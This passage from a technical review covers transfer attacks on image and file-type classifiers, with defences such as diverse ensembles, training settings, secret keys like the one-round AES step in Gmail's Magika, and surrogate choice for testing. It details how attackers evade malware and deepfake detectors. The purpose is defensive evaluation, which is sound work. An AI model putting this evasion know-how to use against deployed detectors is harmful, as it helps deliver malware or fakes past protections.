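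The choice of diversity objective can also matter much less than it does in the table for eight members. *Two is Better than One* (2025) built a compact ensemble and trained it with several of these objectives in turn. On CIFAR-10, replacing GAL's objective with DVERGE's changed none of the reported results by more than 1.3 points, so the 43-point gap that Yang and colleagues measured probably depends on the rest of the training.

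### The attacker's surrogate is not a member

All three methods compare the members with one another, but the attacker crafts the perturbation on a different model. In the voting example, the attacker might happen to train a surrogate in which each weight has the sign that most members share. Its cosine with each member would be 0.5, and it would produce the perturbation in the table's last row.

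Geometry limits, to some extent, how well a surrogate's gradient can align with those of several members at once. If the members' gradients are mutually perpendicular, the squares of the surrogate's cosines with them add up to at most 1. With three members, the surrogate can have a cosine of up to 0.58 with each, or 0.71 with each of the two needed for a majority. With nine members, a majority is five, and the surrogate can reach 0.45 with each of those. Adding members therefore helps, but slowly, and only if their gradients really are perpendicular.

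DVERGE fell from 65.0% to 32.0% against an attacker who had no access to the ensemble's weights but trained another ensemble by the same method. Kariyappa and Qureshi had already suggested that diverse ensembles might make better surrogates, though they did not test it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports that attacks using variants of a single network as surrogates tend to do worse than other multi-surrogate attacks, largely because the variants are too alike.

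A defender who knows the likely surrogates can train against them directly, which may explain why PubDef did better than DVERGE and TRS on CIFAR-10. A company that publishes one model and deploys another can also train the private model to differ from the public one.

### Ordinary training settings

A target model can be made to differ more from likely surrogates without a special training objective. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, presented at AAAI, Zimmer and Karame (2026) varied four settings that every developer has to choose: the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters; weight decay; momentum, which carries part of each step into the next; and batch size, the number of images per step.

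The transfer attack used ten surrogates of various designs, and the query attack was Square with 500 queries per image. Both had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the effect of the learning rate, which is usually 0.1 here.

| Target | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
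| One ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| One ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Three members trained on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Three members trained on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| One model, ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| One model, ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

Lowering the learning rate raised accuracy under transfer attacks but reduced it under query attacks. Larger batches had much the same effect on a single model, with smaller drawbacks. Going from 128 to 2,048 images per batch raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 27%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 91% and accuracy under the query attack fell from 34% to 28%. On ImageNet the tradeoff is poor, because a 9-point gain in accuracy under the transfer attack comes with a 22-point drop in clean accuracy.

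Zimmer and Karame explain the split by smoothness. A high learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, on which a query attacker needs a larger perturbation, while a low rate produces a less smooth model, whose gradients match those of the attacker's surrogates less well. They adapt the TRS bound to argue that the lack of smoothness itself reduces transfer, but their printed formula does not support this, because a less smooth target makes the denominator smaller and the bound higher. Lower gradient similarity is a better explanation for the reduced transfer. In the extended version of the study, Zimmer and Karame compared targets with a surrogate trained at the usual rate, and the median cosine similarity fell from about 0.25 towards 0 as the target's learning rate fell. This explanation also removes most of the apparent conflict with TRS, which smooths its members while making their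 gradients less similar.

The weight decay results are harder to reconcile with those of Demontis and colleagues, who found that more regularised targets resisted attacks better. Here, weaker weight decay generally improved resistance to transfer, though the single model's results varied erratically from one weight decay value to the next. The newer result is probably the better guide for deep image networks because it comes from tests on them.

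To find a compromise, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each type of target, looking for good accuracy under the worse of the two attacks. They allowed clean accuracy to fall up to five points below the single-model baseline. The last row is calculated from the differences they report.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tuned model | 87% | 51% | 30% |
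| Seven tuned members, all trained on the full data | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five tuned members, separate data | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three tuned members, separate data with uneven classes | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Ensembles give the better compromise, because combining members makes up for some of each member's lack of robustness to queries. Adversarial training still beats all of them under both attacks and loses only one to four points of clean accuracy. The argument for tuning is that it takes less compute. The tuned models needed 41 passes through the data on average instead of 186, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

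The best hyperparameters were different for single models and ensembles. The best single model was trained with a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the usual value, and its resistance came from large batches and very weak weight decay. The best five-member ensemble was trained with a learning rate of 0.0017, small batches and strong weight decay.

The study trained all ten surrogates with the usual settings, so it measures how well a target trained with unusual settings resists an attacker who uses the usual ones. An attacker who guesses the defender's settings can train surrogates the same way with no extra effort. DVERGE lost half its adversarial accuracy in an equivalent test of this attack, so a defender should test a tuned model against such surrogates before relying on the gain.

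## Keeping part of the deployed model secret

Unusual training settings are a poor secret because an attacker can try several. Google needed a better secret after researchers showed that anyone could download the exact network that sorted attachments in Gmail. Milad Nasr and colleagues tested six fixes in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

### Why a misrouted file matters

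Gmail scans attachments in stages because running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. A quick check first looks for signatures of known malware. Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, then helps choose which specialised scanner examines the file. If Magika misidentifies a PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to a Windows scanner, which can miss malicious code in a PDF. An attacker who fools Magika may therefore avoid the PDF scanner, which is much harder to fool.

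The version of Magika in the study takes 1,536 bytes from each file, split equally between the beginning, middle and end, and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. Its developers released it as open-source software in 2024 and warned that they had not designed it to withstand adversarial examples. Gmail adopted it anyway because it identified many important file types more accurately than the older rules. Gmail used the published weights in production, so anyone could download them and mount a white-box attack.

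With this access, an attacker who changed 13 bytes could make Magika misidentify 90% of files, and the files still worked. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also sent one malicious PDF through the whole pipeline to another of their own accounts. The 90% rate covers only misidentification. Delivering malware also requires getting past Gmail's other checks, as the researchers did, so their one delivery proves that the risk is real but doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

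The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but an attacker can change as many as they like as long as the file still works. Nobody inspects the bytes of an attachment, so the changes don't have to be invisible to a person, as they do in a picture.

### Secrets that extra surrogates overcame

In the defence tests, the attacker knew how the defender trained the private model but not its weights or the secret behind the defence. The attacker could train surrogates on similar data, and the researchers collected 20 million files for training them. The test set had 1,130 files, ten of each type.

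The simplest defence was to retrain Magika with a new random seed and keep the new weights private. This cut the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of that loss by using extra surrogate models.

Keeping the architecture private also made the public model a worse surrogate. The attacker responded by training surrogates with one to four convolutional layers and various filter sizes, each at least 95% accurate. Adversarial examples crafted on a varied group of these surrogates transferred better than examples from a single model, although Nasr and colleagues note that this cannot guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

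The next defense was to hide the preprocessing. The private model still took 1,536 bytes, but from positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate. But an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions got the success rate back above 90%. An attacker who could first query the target narrowed down the positions and needed fewer surrogates.

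Adversarial training was the only one of these four defences that substantially reduced clean accuracy. The researchers trained the private model on examples crafted on the public one, much as PubDef does with several public models. Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when training allowed 10 changed bytes, and below 90% when it allowed 15. Google reports that Magika processes hundreds of billions of files a week, so a drop of two percentage points could mean billions of extra mistakes. The protection also ended abruptly, with the attack's success rate approaching 100% once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for.

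### Making the published model a poor surrogate

The fifth defence changes the public model but not the private one. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) proposes it for companies that keep a large model on a server and publish a smaller version for phones. A company can make the smaller version by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation), deleting weights (pruning), or training a small network to imitate the large one (distillation). All three can give the attacker a surrogate that closely resembles the target.

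To measure the danger, they compared the damage from a transfer attack with the damage from a white-box attack on the same server model:

$$\text{relative fooling rate} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{white-box}}}$$

Each *A* is the server model's accuracy on the inputs named. A rate of 1 means the published model is as useful to an attacker as the server's weights. The evaluation also included a query attack that uses the published model as a guide and makes at most 4,000 queries per image. The table gives results for a ResNet50 on the server, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The fooling rates are for PGD.

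| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10: fooling rate | CIFAR-10: query attack | ImageNet: fooling rate | ImageNet: query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 28%, 3,047 queries | Not applicable | 38%, 2,559 queries |
| A separately trained ResNet50 | 0.66 | 82%, 864 queries | 0.74 | 87%, 650 queries |
| A quantised copy of the server model | 1.00 | 100%, 14 queries | 1.00 | 100%, 12 queries |
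| The quantised copy after the defence | 0.31 | 74%, 1,132 queries | 0.91 | 97%, 240 queries |

The third row describes a real product, Amazon's SageMaker Edge. When Hong and colleagues tried it, the on-device model was functionally identical to the server model, and attacks succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. Their similar attack on a model from Google's AutoML did little better than one using unrelated surrogates. However, they had to approximate that model's gradients, and the service accepted only whole-number pixel values, which rounded away parts of the perturbation.

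Their defence, similarity unpairing, fine-tunes the model before publication so that its input gradients stop matching the server model's. If *f* is the server model and *f*′ the version for publication, training minimises

$$L\big(f'(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y),\;\nabla_x L(f'(x),y)\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the published model accurate. The second penalises gradients that point the same way as the server model's, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Penalising similar outputs helped less, and penalising similar internal activations did not help.

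In the toy example, a company that publishes an exact copy of its classifier lets an attacker lower the target's score by 400. If the company first reverses the copy's weights on the 40 pixels that carry no reliable signal, the copy still works, because the other 60 pixels identify the animal. But an attack crafted on it now lowers the target's score by only 4 × (60 − 40) = 80, and the target still classifies the cat correctly. An attacker who ignores the copy and trains an ordinary surrogate can still lower the score by 240. Unpairing can therefore make the published model useless to an attacker, but it can't protect the target from surrogates the attacker builds alone. Too much unpairing may even leak information, since an attacker who knew that the company had reversed those weights could reverse them back. The safest aim is therefore probably a cosine near zero rather than a strongly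 negative one.

The balance is hard to get right. With a full-size copy on CIFAR-10, a λ of 0.1 left the fooling rate at 1.00. A λ of 1 cut it to 0.09 with 91% clean accuracy, but a λ of 10 brought it back up to 0.86 and lowered clean accuracy to 72%.

The ImageNet results are also much weaker than those on CIFAR-10. After unpairing, the quantised ImageNet copy was still a better surrogate than a separately trained ResNet50, so publishing it would have helped an attacker. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning or a higher learning rate might improve this. Adversarially training the server model first made query attacks harder but was no substitute for unpairing, because the model's quantised and pruned copies still had fooling rates of 0.8 to 1.0.

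Hong and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could defeat unpairing. In the Gmail tests, the attacker knew about the defence and used the same loss to train further versions of the released model. The defence worked against attacks that used the released model alone, but attacks that used many such versions together needed far fewer changed bytes.

### One round of encryption

The defence that Google deployed scrambles the input with a secret key before the network processes it. The researchers based it on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time. AES normally runs for 10 to 14 rounds, each of which swaps every byte for another from a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them together and combines them with part of the key. The full cipher would make every file look random and leave the network nothing to learn, so the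 researchers ran only one round.

One round of AES leaves some patterns intact. Because the key never changes, identical 16-byte blocks always produce the same output, and many file types have characteristic sequences in fixed places. By training on the scrambled bytes, the network learns what those sequences look like under its own key. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes of its block after one full round and all 16 after two. This probably explains why accuracy fell significantly as the researchers added rounds. A mode of AES that makes each block depend on the previous one also reduced accuracy too much.

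The key disrupts transfer because the same change to a file produces different scrambled bytes under different keys. Surrogates trained with other keys therefore tend to give conflicting predictions of which changes would fool the target. The earlier formula for averaging surrogates suggests why training more of them may not help. For retrained copies of a ResNet18, the formula capped the attacker's alignment with the target at 0.37. If a keyed transform cut the shared fraction *p* from 0.135 to 0.01, the cap would fall to 0.10, and an attacker with 512 surrogates would already reach 0.09. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula describes small changes to pixels, not bytes.

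In the main test, the attacker trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and crafted examples to fool all of them. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, 20% of these examples fooled the defended model. One round reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a microsecond per file, and even three rounds added well under a millisecond. Google put this version into production.

The 20% figure may overstate the transfer. Changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes, and the researchers suggest that this explains some of the errors. But the test could have been more demanding. The attack on hidden preprocessing used up to eight times as many surrogates as the AES test, in which every surrogate used the AES step itself. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that examples from entirely unrelated models might still transfer.

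Other attacks also remain possible. An attacker who queries the target directly does better than one who relies on transfer, so the service still has to limit repeated attempts. Someone who steals both the weights and the key has white-box access. An attacker may also find a weakness elsewhere in the pipeline, since the researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being its weakest component.

### Earlier keyed defences and how they failed

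Researchers had been adding keys to image classifiers since 2018. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed placing a keyed transform in front of the classifier and assumed that the attacker knows everything except the key. It also warned that an attacker who can see the transform's output can easily recover the key or train a replacement for the transform.

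A large number of possible keys does not guarantee protection. Suppose a defender shuffles the toy classifier's 100 pixels in a secret order *P* and trains a new model on the shuffled pictures. If *w* holds the ordinary model's weights, the new model can learn the same weights in shuffled order, *Pw*. Its score for a picture *x* is then

$$(Pw)\cdot(Px) = w\cdot x$$

The keyed model gives every picture the same score as the ordinary one, so a perturbation crafted on an ordinary surrogate transfers as well as before. None of the roughly $10^{158}$ possible pixel orders reduces this transfer. The key protects a model only to the extent that it changes what the model learns. Shuffling does change what deep image networks learn, because they rely on neighbouring pixels.

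Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, put the key inside the network instead. They wanted to stop someone from buying a cheap home security camera and using it to attack a bank's camera that runs the same classifier. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) had already suggested giving mass-market and industrial products different keys. In Sitatapatra, the key defines a range of internal activations that the network is trained to avoid on ordinary pictures. If an input produces activations in that range, the system raises an alarm. The key also sets random scaling factors that tend to give different copies different gradients. Together these steps increase computation by 0.6% to 7.5%.

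The protection against small perturbations was modest. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 was 59.4% accurate on one-step adversarial examples that were crafted on a network with a different key and changed pixels by about 5 levels. Accuracy was 50.2% when the two networks had no keys and differed only in their starting weights. The detector flagged about 1% of the examples with 5-level changes and 93% of those with changes of about 38 levels. When two keys differed in a single coefficient, examples crafted on the first network worked almost equally well on the second, but those crafted on the second did not work as well on the first.

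Shumailov and colleagues also found that an adversarial example can reveal which key it came from, so a manufacturer could trace an attack to the compromised device. For one-step attacks and sufficiently different keys, about 90% of the attributions to a key were correct. When several kinds of attack were mixed together, the method detected fewer than a third of the examples that came from those keys.

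AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, returned to transforming the input. They divided each picture into small squares and used a secret key to shuffle the pixel values within each square, invert half of them, or encrypt half of them. They tested the defense against an attacker who had the model's weights but had to guess the key. With 4 × 4-pixel squares, the version that used encryption was 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 92.3% on unattacked pictures.

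Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the shuffling version under the same assumptions. Without finding the key, they trained a substitute for the secret step that worked with the stolen classifier, then attacked the two together, which reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. A secret key therefore can't make up for stolen weights, though a service that keeps its weights private is not exposed to this particular attack.

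Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, LINAC, and tested it with surrogates that an attacker could train without the target's weights. LINAC uses a secret 64-bit seed to start fitting a tiny neural network to each picture, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures still classified correctly under all four attack methods at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 93.1%.

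| Surrogates | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC models with other keys | 75.6% |
| One adversarially trained model, per-pixel limit | 55.0% |
| One adversarially trained model, overall-length limit | 39.2% |
| All 23 surrogates in the study, each used in turn | 37.0% |

The models that copied the defence were much weaker surrogates than a single adversarially trained model unrelated to it, so there is good reason to doubt that 512 AES models are the strongest test of the Gmail defence. A defender who uses a key should also attack the system from models without a key, including robust models.

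Later work combines several keyed models. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites evidence that shuffling with different keys reduces transfer even between models of the same architecture. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) builds on the same finding for vision transformers. The LINAC results suggest that low transfer between keys is not enough for defense, because the attacker does not have to use a keyed surrogate.

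### When a secret is worth keeping

Cryptographers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

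The secrets in the Gmail tests are all harder to replace than an ordinary password or encryption key, because each new one requires retraining the model. Retraining is practical for Magika, which takes up only a few megabytes, but could be very expensive for a large image model. The difficulty is greater for models on customers' devices. Shumailov and colleagues think a manufacturer could give each bank its own key, but not each camera that sells for a few dollars. They suggest dividing mass-market products into perhaps several dozen families, so that one compromised camera exposes only its own family.

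The hidden byte positions fail the second condition, since queries helped the attacker narrow them down. The AES key is more likely to meet it because the scrambled bytes never leave Google's servers. Nobody has shown that queries reveal the key, but the published tests focus on transfer and do not rule this out.

A defender also needs to know how many alternatives the attacker has to cover. For a new seed, the first few surrogates recover most of the attack's success. For the byte positions, 4,096 were enough. A key offers far more alternatives, but the protection depends on how differently the model behaves under each one. When Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 wrong keys on LINAC, the classifier was still about 30% accurate on average and 57% accurate with the best wrong key, compared with 10% for guessing. Even quite different keys therefore kept some of the same information. A defender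 can judge a key's protection better by measuring transfer between models with different keys than by counting the possible keys.

Finally, the transform must not destroy the information the model uses. Nasr and colleagues suspect that their defence works because file types differ so much that a network can tell them apart even after scrambling. They are unsure it would work on harder tasks, where the differences are subtler. AprilPyone and Kiya's results on CIFAR-10, where an undefended model was 95.5% accurate, show how quickly shuffling can damage image recognition.

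| Area within which the key acts | Shuffled pixel values | Half the values inverted | Half the values encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 pixels | 94.5% | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 91.8% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 85.1% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 76.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| Whole picture | 65.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

On ImageNet, the undefended model reached 73.7% accuracy. All three transforms stayed above 72% with 4 × 4 squares, while an earlier method that shuffled pixels across the whole image reached 10.0%. Mild scrambling can therefore preserve most of the model's accuracy, but it may protect very little. Inverting half the values in squares of 16 × 16 pixels kept clean accuracy at 92.7%, yet PGD with a guessed key succeeded 99% of the time.

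The encrypted version seems to be an exception, since it kept its accuracy and resisted the original attacks. It leaves half the values in each square untouched, which gives the network plenty of usable information. That information may be just as useful to an attacker, but Rusu and colleagues reported no test of this. AES would probably damage pictures more, because it changes every byte and mixes neighbouring bytes, so small differences in brightness would become large and irregular. For image recognition, a defender should treat keyed transforms as experimental and rely mainly on training the model to resist perturbations.

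### What to publish and what to withhold

Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding how a secure system works can make it harder to attack, but argues from decades of experience that opacity indirectly weakens systems. The Gmail case supports both points. Publishing Magika's weights made the attack easy, but it also let researchers find the weakness and work with Google to fix it.

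The weights are the most important part to withhold. A company should not deploy weights it has published, or publish a quantised or pruned copy of a model it relies on. Hong and colleagues advise treating any server model as insecure if its owner has already released such a copy. The remedy for Magika was to keep the public model available and deploy a different one.

Keeping the code and architecture secret helps less, because an attacker with several surrogates can largely do without them. Nasr and colleagues published the code for their AES defence but kept the key and private weights secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's rule. They also withheld their proprietary training data, as well as the attack code, which criminals could have used in malware campaigns.

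If a company wants to publish a model for the same task, the safest choice is to train it separately, with different data and a different architecture. Hong and colleagues call this a perfect but uninteresting solution, because it gives attackers nothing they could not have made themselves. Separate training also means maintaining two training pipelines, and a small model trained from scratch is often less accurate than one derived from a large model. A company that can't accept these drawbacks can use unpairing, but should first check that the published model is no more useful as a surrogate than a model an outsider could train.

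This check may need to be repeated with every release. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced a new public version that recognises more than 200 file types, and an attacker can keep both the old and new versions. Hong and colleagues tested only one published model and do not know whether a series of slightly different releases would help an attacker more.

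## Choosing the surrogates for a test

A transfer success rate depends on both the surrogate and the target, so a low rate may show only that the tester chose a poor surrogate. If the tester's surrogate agrees with the toy target on 50 of the 100 weights, the changes to the target's score cancel out. The score stays at +150, and the tester may conclude that the target is robust. An attacker whose surrogate agrees on 80 weights would lower the same score to −90.

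A high success rate is harder to dismiss than a low one because the attack worked. But Wang and colleagues found that the choice of surrogate can inflate success rates when the test is lenient in other ways.

### One surrogate compared with a pool

The deepfake study gives an idea of how large the error can be. It covers 60 detectors that differ in backbone, pretraining and training data. Mamede and colleagues first averaged the attack success rate against each target over all the surrogates. They then counted an image as a success if the example from any surrogate in a pool fooled the target.

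| What counts as a success | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example from one surrogate, on average | 7.21% | 19.52% | Not applicable |
| Any example from a restricted pool | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Any example from all 59 other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The restricted pool left out every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had been trained on every kind of fake the target was trained on. This left 30 surrogates for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four. The full pool and both attacks produced 118 altered versions of each image, and for 63.06% of images at least one version fooled even the most resistant detector.

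The restricted pool still included surrogates with the same pretraining as the target, the factor that helped CW-EOT most. When the pretraining matched, CW-EOT succeeded 27% or 33% of the time on average, depending on the kind of pretraining, compared with 6% or 12% when it did not. The 64.48% is therefore probably too high for an attacker who cannot guess which pretrained base the target uses.

The pool figures are also upper bounds for an attacker who gets no feedback. Suppose surrogate A's examples fool the target on half the images and surrogate B's fool it on the other half. The pool's success rate is 100%, but an attacker who can send only one version of each image doesn't know which will work, and succeeds half the time whichever they choose. They would have to see the target's answers or send every version to reach the pool figure.

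Some attackers can try all 118 versions. The photo-sharing site described earlier lets each account upload 50 pictures a day and shows whether they appear, so one account could do this in three days. A better attack could also exceed the pool figures. Mamede and colleagues crafted each example on a single surrogate, and an example crafted on several at once might fool targets that all 118 versions missed.

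### Counting retries

Between one try and 118, the result depends on how much the tries have in common. If each CW-EOT example had an independent 19.52% chance of success, ten tries would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.1952)^{10}\approx 0.89$$

By the same formula, 59 independent tries would all fail on about three images in a million. The 59 surrogates actually succeeded on 90.01% of images and failed on about one in ten, so the tries were far from independent.

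One reason is that some images are easier to attack than others. Suppose 20% of images are easy, with a 70% chance of success per try, and the other 80% are hard, with a 7% chance. The average per try is 19.6%, almost the same as before, but ten tries now succeed on only 61% of images. The first few tries succeed on nearly all the easy images, which leaves mostly hard ones for the later tries. Surrogates also resemble one another, so when one fails on an image, a second with the same backbone or training data is likely to fail too. An attacker or tester choosing ten surrogates should therefore choose ten different kinds.

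The calculation changes again if a failure can expose the attacker. Let *q* be the chance that a try succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed try gets the attacker caught and shut out for good. To succeed on a later try, the attacker has to fail without being caught on every earlier one. Over *k* independent tries, the chance of success is

$$q\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},\qquad r=(1-q)(1-d)$$

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker | Success within ten tries |
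|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 19.5% |

If every failure exposes the attacker, only the first try counts, so the relevant figure is the success rate for one well-chosen surrogate. This might be the case for someone trying to pass a bank's identity check with a fake face. On the photo-sharing site, a banned user can open another free account and try again, so later tries also count unless the site can recognise a returning user or picture.

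### What the attacker can build

Which surrogates belong in a test depends on what the attacker knows. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published up to 2023, and sorted them by four properties of the attacker:

- whether they can query the target before sending the final input
- whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them
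- whether their data overlaps with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all
- whether they have enough data to train a good model

The second property matters only if the attacker can send queries, so there are 24 combinations. The review found no published attack for 12 of them. In eight of those 12, the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case, since anyone can collect many roughly similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private data.

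Academic tests often train the surrogate and the target on the same public dataset. This can overstate the danger to a target trained on private data, because attacks can become much weaker when the two models share no training data. A tester who uses only ready-made public models can understate the danger, because the test will miss an attacker who collects pictures and trains a surrogate for the target's exact task. For a target trained on private data, the tester should therefore train at least one surrogate on data that an outsider could realistically collect.

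### Assembling the surrogates

Public models are the easiest surrogates to start with, and they should cover several types of training. The four types used for PubDef are a reasonable minimum: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained model, and models trained on corrupted images. PubDef's accuracy under attack fell by as much as 32 points when one type was missing from its training, and a test that leaves out a type could miss a weakness of that size. If the defence was trained on public models, some models of each type should be kept for testing only.

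At least one surrogate should have the same kind of defence as the target. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the best attack from an undefended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points on average, while the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.19 points. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.67 and 8.15 points. Most earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, so they probably overstate how robust defended targets are. Undefended surrogates did much better than defended ones against undefended targets, so a tester who isn't sure which kind will work should try both.

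The defended surrogate need not be the most robust one available. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under white-box attack and picked one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success against other defended models was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the more robust ones had no consistent advantage.

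For purifiers, strength matters more, because examples crafted through a simple filter rarely succeed against a diffusion purifier. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the purifier whose sensitivity map has the fewest sensitive pixels, because perturbations confined to those pixels are more likely to fall where other purifiers are also sensitive.

The set should also include both convolutional networks and vision transformers. In *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023), examples crafted only on convolutional networks transferred poorly to transformers, while those crafted only on transformers transferred well to convolutional networks. Mamede and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions among deepfake detectors. They also found no kind of pretraining or training data that consistently made better surrogates.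 A tester therefore cannot rely on one generally strong surrogate and should look for models that resemble the target, including its pretrained base if that is public.

Comparing candidate surrogates by success rate alone can be misleading. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (Maho, 2023) points out that a robust surrogate takes a large perturbation to fool, and that a perturbation that large will also fool almost any weaker target. The high success rate then comes from the size of the perturbation. The problem mainly affects attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and using the same perturbation budget for every surrogate removes most of it.

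The next surrogates are retrained copies of the target, which represent an attacker who has the training code or guesses the design and settings correctly. One copy is not enough, since averaging over nine removed most of the protection that a secret seed had provided. If retraining takes too much computation, the tester can collect several networks from a single training run, as Gubri and colleagues did. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead disturbs a surrogate's parameters and internal representations and looks for adversarial perturbations that still work. This could stand in for some of the variation between training runs, but probably not for a different design or different data.

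Testing a defence that relies on a secret requires surrogates trained with the same defence but different secrets. For a keyed transform, this means new keys as well as new starting weights. Attacks from surrogates trained with DVERGE's own method cut its accuracy to half of what it was against attacks from ordinary surrogates. The test also needs surrogates without the defence, because attacks from a robust model without a key did more damage to LINAC than attacks from keyed copies did.

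The last kind of surrogate is a copy trained on the target's answers. Suya and colleagues note that such a copy only has to share the target's weaknesses, which should be easier than reproducing all its answers. However, older methods of training copies fail on complex image tasks, and one newer method needs at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10. At 50 queries a day, one account would need about 219 years to send that many, though 1,000 accounts could do it in 80 days. The tester should train the copy with only as many queries as the threat model allows. Fine-tuning a public model on the target's answers will probably make better use of a small number of queries than training a copy from scratch.

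### Attacking several surrogates at once

A pool gives the attacker many examples to try. An ensemble attack produces a single example by attacking several surrogates together, so it is the better test of an attacker who gets only one try. In outline, the attacker finds a perturbation

$$\delta(w)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,L_i(x+\delta)$$

where $L_i$ measures how far surrogate *i* is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants, $w_i$ is the weight given to that surrogate, and *m* is the number of surrogates. Some published attacks then query the target a few times and adjust the weights in favour of the surrogates that seem most like it.

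*TransferBench* (NeurIPS 2025) tested whether this adjustment helps by comparing 15 attacks on 11 target models in 17 settings, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some settings the surrogates came from the target's own family of designs, in others they came from different families, and in others the target was a robust model. The published attacks it examined used 3 to 20 surrogates, with the most in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022).

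Adjusting the surrogates' weights never beat weighting them equally. Attackers did better by using their queries only to check whether an example had worked. Success depended mostly on which surrogates they used, and fell sharply when the surrogates came from a different family than the target. The researchers concluded that surrogates similar to the target, rather than better algorithms, explained most of the gains reported earlier. A tester can therefore use equal weights and spend the time saved finding better surrogates.

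Queries can still help an attacker who has surrogates. Suya and colleagues crafted examples on four surrogates and ran the query attack Square only on those that failed to transfer. Every attack succeeded, averaging 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square alone. The queries searched directly for a better perturbation instead of adjusting the weights. If the threat model allows about a hundred queries per picture, the test should include this combination.

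### Choosing surrogates by measured similarity

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, November 2025) proposes a rule for choosing surrogates from the hundreds of public models that may be available. The rule is for organisations that have to quantify the risk of transferred attacks, for example to comply with the EU's AI Act. Cox and Bunzel argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible, and that the best alternative is to test some that are very similar to the target and some that are very different.

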